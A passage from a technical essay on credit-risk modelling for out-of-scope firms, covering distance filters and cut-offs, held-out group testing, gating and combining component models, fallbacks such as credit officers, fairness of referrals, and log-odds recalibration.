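| 6 | 0.40 | 3 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 6 | 70% | 3.0 |
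| 8 | 0.70 | 4 | 80% | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 9 | 90% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 16 | 100% | 5.0 |

The last two columns give the curve. If the lender can tolerate an average error of 3 points, it should set the cut-off at 0.55 and accept seven firms. At 90% coverage the average is only 3.8, although the forecast for the ninth firm was off by 9. With a limit on the average, the lender therefore accepts some cases that it would reject with a limit on the error at each distance.

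Rejecting firms at random would give an expected error of 5.0 at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this flat line as its baseline. The mean of the last column, known as the area under the curve, summarises the filter's performance. It is 2.9 here, compared with 5.0 for random rejection and 2.5 for a filter that ranked the firms by their actual errors. Ten firms are far too few to rely on. The procedure in the same paper therefore requires a confidence level as well as a target risk before it returns a cut-off.

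If the lender measures error in default prediction by counting wrong yes-or-no predictions, a filter can look good just by rejecting risky firms, whether or not their PDs were right. Pugnana (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, points out that credit scoring models are judged by how well they rank borrowers, and presents a method that trades coverage for AUC rather than accuracy. But AUC can fall simply because the accepted firms are more alike in risk. The safest test is to compare predicted with observed defaults, separately for accepted and rejected firms.

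### False alarms and the cost of a cut-off

The curve does not show how many of the flagged firms are really foreign. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 5% are out of scope. Its filter catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| In scope | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

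Only 400 of the 875 flagged firms, or 46%, are out of scope. That is still much better than picking firms at random, since only 5% of all firms are out of scope. But credit officers may stop looking closely if they find nothing odd about more than half of the flagged firms. To make 90% of the flags correct and still catch 80% of the out-of-scope firms, the filter could wrongly flag only about 44 of the 9,500 in-scope firms, or 0.5%.

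The problem is worse if the lender applies its scope rules first, as it should. Those rules remove the firms with a foreign sector code or legal form, and perhaps 1% of the remaining firms differ from the training data in some other way. Of every 10,000 remaining firms, the same filter then flags 575, of which 80 (14%) are foreign.

Whether so many false alarms are worth having depends on what they cost. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule for a mixture of familiar and foreign cases. The lender should reject a firm if

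r + (b − c) × π/(1 − π) × g > a

Here r is the expected loss from using the model on an in-scope firm with these accounts, a is the loss from rejecting an in-scope firm, b is the loss from using the model on a foreign firm, and c is the loss from rejecting a foreign firm. The share of foreign firms is π, and g is the frequency of these accounts among foreign firms divided by their frequency among in-scope firms.

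Suppose r is 100 euros, a credit officer's review costs 400 euros for any firm, and scoring a foreign firm costs 4,000 euros on average. The lender should then reject a firm once g exceeds 1.6 if π is 5%, or about 8 if π is 1%. Under the formula, a firm can deserve rejection because r is high, because g is high, or because both are fairly high, so neither distance nor the model's own uncertainty is enough alone.

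A lender rarely knows g, because estimating it requires a good sample of foreign firms. It can still compare a few cut-offs using the same costs. The table gives the total cost, in millions of euros, of 10,000 applications.

| Cut-off | In-scope firms flagged | Foreign firms caught | Cost if 5% are foreign | Cost if 1% are foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15% | 92% | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| Medium | 5% | 80% | 1.65 | 1.25 |
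| Lenient | 1% | 60% | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 2.95 | 1.39 |

The medium cut-off costs least when 5% of applicants are foreign, and the lenient cut-off costs least when 1% are. With 1% foreign, the strict filter costs more than no filter. This comparison assumes the lender knows the costs, the share of foreign firms and the share that each cut-off catches. Franc and colleagues admit that the costs are often hard to express in a common unit, so they offer a version without costs or π. The user sets a minimum share of in-scope cases to accept and a maximum share of foreign cases to accept, then minimises the error among the accepted in-scope cases.

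### Holding out whole groups

The lender cannot estimate the 80% in this example from a random test sample. If it sets aside a random fifth of its accounts, every sector and legal form in the test is almost certainly in the training data too, so hardly any test case is foreign. A sound test leaves out a whole sector, size class or legal form when fitting both the model and the filter, then treats the firms in that group as new applicants.

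The lender also has to keep the groups that set the cut-off apart from those that judge it. With eleven sectors it could do so as follows:

1. Put one sector aside as the judge, say trade.
2. Leave out each of the other ten in turn, fit the model and the distance score on the remaining nine, and record the left-out firms' distances and outcomes.
3. Choose the cut-off from these ten sets of results.
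4. Refit on all ten sectors and apply the model and the cut-off to trade.
5. Repeat with every other sector as the judge.

This takes 66 different fits, 55 that leave out two sectors and 11 that leave out one, which is very little computing for a logistic regression. The number of sectors is the tighter limit. Even with 300,000 sets of accounts, the lender has only eleven tests of how its filter treats a new sector, and some of those sectors may have had only ten or twenty failures.

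Dang and colleagues set cut-offs for 24 image filters using four different sets of data and tested them on nine kinds of threat, such as unknown objects, blur and deliberate tampering. Cut-offs did best when the set contained ordinary images and examples of the threat used in the test. When the threat was unforeseen, adding examples of the other eight did not help, and ordinary images alone, with the balanced measure, worked at least as well. A lender that expects shops should therefore set its cut-off with shops rather than with every odd firm it can find. The result also means that a published figure overstates how well a filter will handle unforeseen cases if the researchers tuned it on part of the foreign data used to test it.

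A poorly chosen measure can produce an unusable cut-off. They first used F1, and in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting cut-off rejected every case because the sets contained very different numbers of correct and wrong predictions.

### Measuring the errors removed

A filter can be good at recognising foreign firms without improving any decision. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every foreign image and accepted every familiar one, in 54 combinations of data and neural network. Even when the foreign images showed objects the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.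 The team also compared six real filters, and found that ranking them by foreign images recognised gave a different order from ranking them by errors caught. They recommend judging filters by errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about landing aircraft by camera, also distinguishes recognising foreign inputs from catching errors.

Suppose the lender's held-out sectors contain 6,000 firms. The filter accepts 4,000, for which the model predicted 80 defaults and 88 occurred. It rejects the other 2,000, for which the model predicted 40 defaults and 70 occurred. Defaults were 10% above the prediction among accepted firms and 75% above it among rejected ones, so the filter is rejecting firms for which the model is less accurate. If both figures had been 30%, the filter would have been sorting firms by how unusual they are, but the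 PDs would have been no more accurate for the firms it accepted than for those it rejected.

Holding out legal forms is an especially informative test. A group of cooperatives with accounts like those of ordinary manufacturers would pass any distance filter, so any errors in their PDs would appear among the accepted firms.

### Matching the test to the applicants

Leaving out whole sectors shows how the model performs on a new kind of firm, but it underestimates performance on a portfolio of mostly familiar firms. Environmental scientists have argued for years about which kind of test to use, because the results differ so much. For a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms), the model explained 46% of the variation when researchers held out random points and 19% when they held out whole areas.

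Linnenbrink and colleagues propose a solution called prediction-domain adaptive evaluation. The analyst measures how far each place on the map lies from its nearest training point, then chooses folds so that held-out points lie about as far from the remaining ones. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the folds and weight the errors. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are close to the training firms, where the profit model's average error is 2.5 points, and half are further away, where it is 6. Testing on random rows would give an error of about 2.5, and holding out a distant size class would give about 6. A matched test would use both kinds of case equally and give 4.25, the correct average for this portfolio.

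They tested the idea on a simulated map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, where the true values were known. They trained a random forest with 28 inputs on sample points that were random, biased towards some areas, clustered, or confined to a different region from the one it had to predict, and repeated each design 100 times. Random folds underestimated the error unless the sample points were random. In every design except the separate region, holding out blocks of the map put the test points much farther from the training data than the locations to be predicted were, and such tests tend to overstate the error. Matched folds were reliable in those same designs. When the model had to predict a separate region, all the methods underestimated the error, because no way of splitting the training data could reproduce conditions it did not contain.

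The estimates came closer to the true error when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only predictions inside the area of applicability. This supports using a filter and an error estimate together, both based on the same folds. Random folds gave a very low error, but for a much smaller area. The evidence is limited to one simulated outcome in one region, and matched distances don't protect against changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome that are caused by something outside the inputs. Linnenbrink and colleagues say that only a probability sample from the area of prediction gives an unbiased estimate. For a lender, that means taking a random sample of its actual applicants and waiting for their outcomes, which fits the European Banking Authority's view that test data should be representative.

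### What carries over from image benchmarks

Most research on detecting foreign cases uses photographs, and recent papers have found serious faults in how it measures performance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark's supposedly foreign set contained a class the model had trained on. The detector's AUC, here the chance that it ranks a foreign case as more unusual than a familiar one, was 0.326 before the correction and 0.911 after. The same mistake can happen with company data. If the lender's test set of "traders" contains workshops with outdated codes, a good filter will accept them and score poorly, so somebody should check a sample of the codes by hand.

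An AUC below 0.5 can also be genuine. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on natural photographs and on medical images of tissue. One detector scored 98.5 out of 100 on photographs of plants and animals but 43.6 on tissue, which is worse than guessing, while detectors based on density still worked well. D² would fail in the same way on a group of cooperatives whose accounts all lie near the manufacturers' average. Their scores would be close to zero, while a typical manufacturer scores between 2 and 3, so the filter would rate the cooperatives as more typical. Good results on other data are therefore a weak reason to choose a detector.

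Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model learns only what helps with its own task, so it may never learn what distinguishes a foreign case. They trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A distance score on the network's internal features had an AUC of 0.537, because the training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. On larger models, keeping only the features that best distinguished the foreign cases raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked for one foreign set made detection worse on others, and choosing them requires examples of the foreign cases.

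The same is true of accounting ratios chosen to predict default among manufacturers. Adding stock as a share of assets might help the filter detect shops but not landlords. Unlike the image researchers, however, a lender can look up each firm's legal form and sector in a register, albeit an imperfect one, so the filter doesn't need to infer them.

A network trained only on cats and trucks cannot classify a frog correctly, but a model trained on manufacturers can still give accurate PDs for shops, and the lender finds out within a year or so whether it has. If the PDs for a held-out group prove accurate, the lender can widen the scope rules to include that group, even if the distance filter would have rejected most of its firms.

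## Switching off a component and choosing what replaces it

A lender rarely relies on a single model. It might combine models of a firm's accounts, how promptly the firm pays its suppliers, and its bank transactions. In the example, the accounts model was trained on the 1,000 manufacturers. The payment-history model was trained on 50,000 firms of every sector and legal form, including 900 cooperatives, and the bank-account model on 8,000 of the lender's own customers, mostly shops and tradespeople. The retail cooperative is unlike the firms in the accounts model's training data but similar to firms in the other two training sets.

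Each component therefore needs its own filter, with scope rules, a distance score and a cut-off based on its own training data. A single filter over all the inputs might reject the cooperative and discard two usable PDs. Or the cooperative's ordinary payment record might hide its odd accounts, as irrelevant inputs can hide an unusual firm from D², and the filter would let all three models through. For a machine-parts GmbH that has just moved its account from another bank, the accounts model is fine, but the bank-account model needs switching off because it requires a year of transactions.

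### The hard gate

A hard gate uses a component fully or not at all. If w is a component's weight, p its PD, and g is 1 when its filter accepts the firm and 0 when it does not, the combined result is

PD = Σ wᵢgᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢgᵢ

The accounts model's PD for the cooperative was 2.3%, rounded here to 2%.

| Component | Weight | PD | Weight × PD, all on | Weight × PD, accounts model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
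| Accounts | 0.5 | 2% | 1.0 | none |
| Payment history | 0.3 | 6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bank account | 0.2 | 9% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sum of live weights | | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Combined PD | | | 4.6% | 7.2% |

Dividing by the live weights has a theoretical basis in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues. The paper studies predictors that answer on some cases and "sleep" on the rest, such as one that classifies a news article only if it contains a certain word. Its method averages the awake predictors with rescaled weights, then adjusts only their weights once the outcome is known. If the cooperative defaults, the payment-history weight falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × 6/7.2 = 0.25, and the bank-account weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 9/7.2 = 0.25. The accounts model's weight stays at 0.5 for the next manufacturer.

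Freund and colleagues prove that, over time, this method does nearly as well as the best fixed mixture of the same predictors, whichever of them are awake. Because the guarantee is only relative to those predictors, it helps little if all the awake ones are poor. It also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, but a lender waits a year for it.

A common mistake is to record the missing score as zero and keep the old weights. The cooperative's PD is then 0 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6%, half of what the two live models imply, because the formula treats a missing score as certainty that the firm won't default. In systems that average log-odds instead of PDs, a zero stands for a PD of 50%, so the same mistake gives 21.6%. Filling in the manufacturers' average of 3% gives 5.1%, but half the weight is then on a number that contains no information about the firm. The software should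 store the score as missing, together with the reason, and stop if a later step would use it as a number.

The result jumps at the cut-off even when the arithmetic is right. Two cooperatives with almost the same accounts could fall on either side of it and get PDs of 4.6% and 7.2%. If the lender expects to lose 45% of a defaulted loan, the expected annual loss on 100,000 euros is 2,070 euros for one and 3,240 euros for the other. The jump equals the component's weight times the gap between its PD and that of the rest, here 0.5 × (7.2 − 2) = 2.6 points, so it matters most when a heavily weighted component's PD is far from that of the others.

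Many of the largest language models have the same problem, because they send each input to only a few of their sub-networks. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that an input subject to continuing random disturbance will eventually cross a boundary where the model switches to a different set of sub-networks and its output jumps. They also found that giving partial weight to sub-networks close to the boundary removed the jumps and improved results on language and vision tasks.

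### Why the combined PD loses its calibration

Suppose two models each label firms as weak or solid. Each gives the label "weak" to 80% of the firms that will fail and 20% of those that won't, and their mistakes are independent. If 3% of firms fail, a firm that either model labels "weak" has an 11% chance of failing, and one it labels "solid" has a 0.8% chance. Both models are perfectly calibrated. But a firm that both label "weak" has a 33% chance of failing, and one that both label "solid" has a 0.2% chance. Averaging the two models still gives 11% and 0.8% for these firms, which is too moderate in both cases because two independent labels that agree are stronger evidence than one.

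A weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) review and extend proofs of this general result in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, and propose passing the average through a curve fitted to outcomes. Lenders often do something similar when they adjust a combined score to match observed defaults.

That adjustment is only right for the combination of components it was fitted to. With the accounts model off, the average of the other two has a different spread, so the lender needs another curve. Three components can be active in seven different combinations, and ten components in 1,023. A lender with few defaults can fit a curve only for the most common combinations. For the rest, it has to accept a rougher PD and should note beside the number that it is rougher.

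Rescaling also keeps the payment-history and bank-account weights in the ratio of 3 to 2, which may be wrong without the accounts model. If the payment-history model has a low weight because it largely repeats what is in the accounts, it should get more weight than rescaling gives it once the accounts model is off. The lender can check this easily by refitting the weights of the two models on its past borrowers, including manufacturers, with the accounts model left out.

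With averaged log-odds, the cooperative's figure still jumps from 3.8% with all three models to 7.1% without the accounts model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a useful property of this method. A lender that learns something affecting all the forecasts alike can update each forecast before averaging, or update the average afterwards, and get the same result. A correction for prior shift is one such update.

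### Soft gates

A soft gate lowers a component's weight gradually as the firm gets further from the training data, so g in the formula can be any number between 0 and 1. The table compares a hard gate that closes at a distance of 0.75 with a soft gate that starts to close at 0.5 and is fully closed at 1.0.

| Distance to nearest manufacturer | Soft g | PD, hard gate | PD, soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
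| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

A soft gate removes the jump, so a firm whose distance changes a little from year to year keeps nearly the same PD. But the lender must choose a second limit, and most lenders have barely enough data to choose one. A soft gate also makes it harder to tell an auditor or an applicant whether the lender used the accounts model. It should not replace the scope rules, because a cooperative with a typical manufacturer's accounts has a distance near zero, and the accounts model would get full weight.

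Rescaling can also hide the fact that none of the models suits a firm. If a firm is so unusual that all three components have g = 0.1, the factors of 0.1 cancel and the PD is 4.6%, the same as if all three models suited the firm. The lender therefore has to check the sum of the live weights before dividing by it. Here the sum is 0.1, so the lender should not give a combined PD.

### Gates that learn from data

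The lender could also let a computer work out when to use each model. In a mixture of experts, the analyst fits several sub-models and a gate together, and the gate turns each case's inputs into weights that add up to one. Suppose the manufacturers split into heavy plants and workshops, and the gate gives the workshop expert a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−4 × (sales/assets − 1.4)))

The workshop expert supplies 88% of the PD for a typical workshop, which has sales/assets of 1.9, and 99.9% for the cooperative, which has sales/assets of 3.2, although that expert was trained on no shops. The gate relies more heavily on one expert for the cooperative because its formula was fitted to manufacturers and continues in a straight line beyond them, as the logistic model did.

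Nothing in training would make such a gate close on the cooperative. Fitting changes the gate only to reduce error on the training cases, none of which is a shop. Even if some were, the gate could not switch off every component, because its weights must add up to one. An analyst can add a "no answer" option with a fixed penalty, but the gate would then learn to use it for manufacturers that are hard to predict. To learn to use it for firms outside the training population, the gate would need examples of them, and examples of landlords may not help with shops.

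*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about language systems. A system may send a question containing "load" and "net" to a computing expert because of those words, and that expert then answers confidently about network traffic even if the question was about something else.

Routers are programs that choose which of several language models should answer a query. In *SeLMRoute* (2026), they also chose less accurately on datasets held out of their training, however the researchers represented the queries. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that no router beat always using the best single model on unfamiliar queries when cost did not matter. The researchers sampled only one answer per model and query, so some of the apparent opportunities to beat that model may have been due to chance.

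In dynamic selection, the program finds the past borrowers with known outcomes who are most similar to each applicant, then uses the model or few models that did best on them. Abdoli, Akbari and Shahrabi (2020), in *Dynamic Ensemble Learning for Credit Scoring*, tried 14 versions on about 160,000 loans from Lending Club, an American platform on which individuals lent to each other. With a random forest, the three best versions had an average F1 of 0.214, compared with 0.037 for the plain forest, but AUC was almost the same (0.684 against 0.683). A lower cut-off would produce mostly the same result, since it can raise F1 without changing the ranking. With another type of model, the three best versions did slightly worse than the plain one on both measures.

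Dynamic selection always finds neighbours, however far away they are. For the cooperative, they would be workshops, so the program would pick whichever model is best on workshops. *BPE* (2026) describes a method that gives closer neighbours more weight, which resembles a soft gate, but it only compares the neighbours with one another, so it can't detect when all of them are far away. A lender that uses dynamic selection should set a distance limit and have a fallback for when the neighbours lie beyond it.

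Weights that vary between kinds of firm can help if the lender has outcomes from the new population. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, took five models fitted to one population and 512 cases with known outcomes from another. They compared a single set of weights with separate weights for each of eight regions of the inputs. The gain from separate weights varied widely between datasets and was almost uncorrelated with how much the models disagreed (rank correlation 0.02). Measuring the gain on held-out cases from the new population predicted it well, with a correlation of 0.98 across 12 shifts and 0.83 when they added four more.

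In their simulations, separate weights began to help somewhere between 128 and 256 known outcomes. They also built a procedure that changes the weights only if held-out cases show a reliable gain. In 12 runs, it made two changes, which cut the error by 11% and 16%, and blocked one that would have produced more than 30 times the error of fixed weights. Their outcomes were numbers, such as delays or emissions, and each provides much more information than whether one firm survives. At a default rate of 3%, 256 cooperatives include about eight failures, so a lender that has just started lending to cooperatives should keep the weights fixed.

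### What can take the component's place

If the remaining components can't carry the decision, the lender needs a fallback.

| Fallback | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model with a wider scope | It ranked the group well in a test | Ignores what is special about the group |
| Model for the group | The group has enough failures | Few small groups do |
| Average default rate of the group | The rate is known but data on single firms are poor | Gives every firm in the group the same PD |
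| Credit officer | Large loans, few cases, useful facts outside the data | Slow, expensive and uneven |
| No answer | Every other fallback is untested and a wrong PD would do harm | Somebody still has to decide on the loan |

A firm can be unusual in fewer ways when a model has few inputs, and the lender can often fit such a model to a broader set of firms. Förstemann's pooled model ranked cooperatives only slightly less accurately than their own model did, which is good enough for many purposes. But a simpler model can still fail on an unfamiliar firm, as Z′ did when it rated the cooperative "safe", so it needs its own filter and its own test on the group. The next section covers building a model for the group itself.

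The group average gives every new cooperative the same PD. If 14 of 400 cooperatives defaulted, that PD is 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 6%. This estimate is right on average, which can't be assumed of the accounts model. But if the lender sets prices by it, a cooperative with a true PD of 1% can probably borrow more cheaply elsewhere and one with 10% can't, so the lender ends up with more of the riskier cooperatives and its average PD rises.

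Returning no probability of default (PD) is a sensible fallback for monitoring a portfolio, where a blank with a reason is more useful than a wrong figure. For a loan application, someone else, usually a credit officer, still has to make the decision. Software that treats a missing PD as a refusal rejects applicants without anyone having decided to.

### How good the credit officer is

The best evidence that officers help on unfamiliar firms comes from an experiment with suppliers that sell on credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a scoring company and 428 suppliers, and gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the credit line that the company's model recommended. The suppliers with the slider later had better results in both payments and credit scores. The whole gain came from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence.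 For other borrowers the slider made no difference, except that credit quality got worse where suppliers were competing for the customer, though their sales rose.

A cooperative with three years of filed accounts is unlike the firms that one model was trained on, but it is not opaque in that sense. An officer who has never lent to a cooperative may be no better at judging it than the model. The experiment supports sending a firm to an officer who can find out something that isn't in the data.

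*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The lender's model draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. On average the officers added to profit. They added more when their notes recorded facts such as support from the borrower's family or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, lagged behind colleagues in approvals, or worked at peak hours or around holidays. These findings are correlations, and the profit from following the model is an estimate. Because the study covers only approved loans, it can't show how officers affect the firms they turn away.

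Chen and colleagues also found that officers did worse when they asked again for hard figures that the model had already processed, which they interpret as a sign of distrust in the algorithm. For a foreign firm, I would expect asking again to help, since the model's handling of those figures is in doubt. The effect of fatigue does seem to carry over. If a filter sends a hundred unusual firms to two officers in the last week before a holiday, it replaces a bad PD with the judgement of tired officers.

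In learned deferral, an analyst trains a model together with a rule that passes a case to a human expert when the expert is more likely to be right. According to Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, most such methods assume that the expert is always equally reliable. Their method also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, and it did better than earlier methods on images, medical diagnoses and hate speech. A lender, however, would learn an officer's recent record a year late. A more serious problem, shared by any learned gate, is that a rule trained on manufacturers has not learned to pass a shop to the expert.

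### Live components, records and overrides

Suppose the filters switch off both the accounts model and the payment-history model. Rescaling then gives the cooperative the bank-account model's 9%, so a component with a fifth of the original weight now determines the whole PD. The lender needs a minimum, for example two active components with at least 40% of the original weight between them. With only one model switched off, the cooperative passes with 50%. The 40% is a judgement, but the lender can test it on existing borrowers by switching off components in turn and measuring how much worse the PDs become. If a firm fails two filters, the lender should also be suspicious about the one it passed.

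Which component is switched off can matter more than how many are. The cooperative's probability of default (PD) is 7.2% without the accounts model, but would be 3.5% without the bank-account model. An officer who wants to make the loan therefore has a motive to judge the bank records unreliable. Officers should switch off a component only for a listed reason and with a colleague's approval, and the file should show the PD with and without it. Switching on a component that the filter has rejected needs stronger grounds, such as outcomes from similar firms.

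Overrides help when they are few and well chosen. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators improved on an accurate algorithm by correcting a small number of its mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the factors behind each recommendation barely changed how often they disagreed, but it improved their corrections, mainly when those factors contradicted one another. Lu recommends clear rules on when staff may override the algorithm and a regular review of the results.

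For that review, the record of each case should contain:

- each component's PD, distance and filter result, with the rule that failed
- the weights actually used and the version of each model
- the fallback, the final decision, and who changed what and why
- the eventual outcome

The record should also include the PD from a switched-off component. The lender can calculate it, leave it out of the decision, and compare it with the outcome a year later. Without this record, the lender will never find out whether a filter is rejecting firms for which the model works.

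It is harder to decide whether the officer should see that PD. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare hiding uncertain predictions with showing them beside a warning, and argue that showing them is legally safer in Britain. An uncertain prediction may still contain some information, and hiding it puts some applicants on a separate track with slower and less consistent decisions. The researchers say they don't know whether the warning leads to better decisions. Their argument is about uncertain predictions, but the PD would be misleading for the shops in the constructed example, whose risk ranking was reversed. Officers also tend to stay close to a figure they have seen. It makes sense to show the PD only if it has ranked the group's firms correctly in a test.

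### Who bears the refusals

A filter that improves average accuracy can leave some groups worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the standard early demonstration. In its experiments, classifiers could decline their least confident cases on five image and text datasets, and average accuracy rose on all five. When the classifier answered only half of the cases on a language task, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more cases, because its errors on that group were among its most confident answers.

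The gap came mostly from the model, not from declining cases. When Jones and colleagues first trained the models to be about equally accurate on all groups, declining cases helped every group. But that training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

Later work has looked more at who gets declined. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every cut-off only if the score has the same distribution in all of them. A working distance score can't meet that condition, because it gives higher values to groups unlike the training population. The paper also notes that equal coverage does not mean equal accuracy.

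*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict how school pupils will answer questions and decline to predict in about 20% of cases. The models declined 19% to 22% of cases for every gender group, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. So checking only one characteristic can miss a clear difference in another. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes most methods for comparing only broad groups and overlooking small ones within them.

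The invented lender might find the following among 10,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Sent to an officer | Share of applicants | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger GmbHs | 7,000 | 280 (4%) | 70% | 32% |
| Micro firms | 2,700 | 405 (15%) | 27% | 47% |
| Cooperatives | 300 | 180 (60%) | 3% | 21% |

If a review costs 400 euros, that is 0.04% of a loan of a million euros and 2% of a loan of 20,000. A lender that charges each review to the applicant, or turns down loans too small to cover the cost, will refuse many small firms that nobody has judged to be risky. Spreading the cost of all 865 reviews over the 10,000 applicants would cost each applicant about 35 euros.

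The lender could also set a separate cut-off for each group so that the filter refers 4% of each. For micro firms, this would return about 300 firms beyond the common cut-off to the models and leave only the 108 most unusual for an officer. Equal referral rates are a poor goal if the referrals are justified. It is more useful to track outcomes for each group, including the cases handled by the fallback, and compare the groups on how closely PDs match defaults, the share of applicants refused and the days they waited. If cooperatives wait three weeks and manufacturers one day, the lender can hire an officer who knows cooperatives.

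## Adapting the model to the excluded group

Sending every cooperative to a credit officer gets expensive as the group grows. A lender that refers 180 cooperatives a year at 400 euros each spends 72,000 euros a year. If an adapted model cost 100,000 euros to build and 20,000 a year to maintain, and replaced all the reviews, it would pay for itself in about two years. Reviewing ten landlords a year costs only 4,000 euros, so the lender should keep sending them to the officer.

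The number of defaults in the group then determines which remedies are possible. Eight defaults are enough to estimate the group's odds of default to within a factor of about two, and 23 to within a factor of 1.5. The table lists the remedies roughly in order of how many defaults they need.

| Remedy | Defaults needed in the group | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Shift to a known default rate | None, if another source gives the rate | Prior shift |
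| Refit on reweighted training data | None | Covariate shift, and similar firms in the training data |
| Industry-relative ratios | None | The same position within an industry means the same risk |
| Shift to the group's own defaults | About 10 to 25 | The model ranks the group well |
| Partial pooling | Any number, but a few change little | The group is not much stranger than the other groups |
| Separate model | About 10 for each weight, and more to test it | Future firms in the group resemble past ones |

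### Shifting the log-odds

If only the overall default rate differs, the lender can correct every PD with one number. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance at four medical sites, writes the correction as

logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_new)

where logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and π is the overall rate in each population. If 2% of the training firms defaulted and 5% of the new ones do, the last two terms add 3.89 − 2.94 = 0.95 to every firm's log-odds. A predicted 3% has log-odds of −3.48, which become −2.53, or a PD of about 7.4%. The correction keeps what the accounts say about the firm, which is that its odds of default are about 1.5 times the average, and replaces the average.

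Any error in the old log-odds stays the same size, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the error in the probability can grow. If the firm's PD should have been 2% instead of 3%, the model was wrong by 1 percentage point before the shift and 2.4 after it.

Multiplying every PD by 5/2 would give almost the same answer for this firm, 7.5%, but it would turn a PD of 50% into 125%. Tasche (2025) explains in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that lenders like the log-odds version because it avoids this problem. He also shows that a target rate does not determine the individual PDs. If half of a portfolio has a PD of 1% and half has 9%, a lender that needs an average of 10% could double both figures or give every firm 10%. Giving every firm 10% would require more capital, because the capital requirement rises less steeply at higher PDs. Tasche considers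 it a sensible compromise to assume that the model's AUC is the same in both populations.

The new rate must use the model's definition of default. Official insolvency rates are too low for a model that predicts late payment. Estimating the rate from the new firms' accounts is risky. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that the usual procedure can give the wrong rate when the model is miscalibrated, no matter how many cases it uses.

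*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) compared these options by moving models that detect emotions in text between datasets. It measured the excess Brier score, which is the squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, minus the same gap for a model trained on the new dataset. Across 30 transfers, the average excess was 0.112 without correction and 0.055 after a shift based on the known rates. A shift fitted to outcomes in the new dataset reduced it to 0.031, while estimating the rate without outcomes raised it to 0.122 or more. The benefit of a fitted shift varied widely, with the excess falling from 0.172 to 0.008 for one pair of datasets but only from 0.191 to 0.081 for another.

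The lender's 400 cooperatives show why a fitted shift can differ from one based on known default rates. The model learned from manufacturers with a 3% default rate and gave each cooperative a PD of 2%, but 14 of them (3.5%) defaulted. Moving the rate from 3% to 3.5% in the formula above raises the PDs only to 2.3%. If prior shift alone explained the difference, the cooperatives' accounts would also look weaker, and their average PD before correction would be above 3%, not 2%. The lender should therefore fit the shift to the 14 defaults. The fitted shift is 0.57, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 1.11, so the true odds of default could be from slightly above the model's to three times as high.

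Under concept shift, the correction can make matters worse by hiding the error. In a variant of the earlier example with shops, small shops default at 7.5% and large ones at 2.5%, while the model gives them PDs of 1% and 3%. The overall default rate is 5% against a predicted 2%, a gap that any outcome test would detect. Adding 0.95 to the log-odds raises the PDs to 2.5% and 7.4%. A test on all shops now passes because the average is right, but small shops default three times as often as predicted, and the model still ranks them as safer than large ones.

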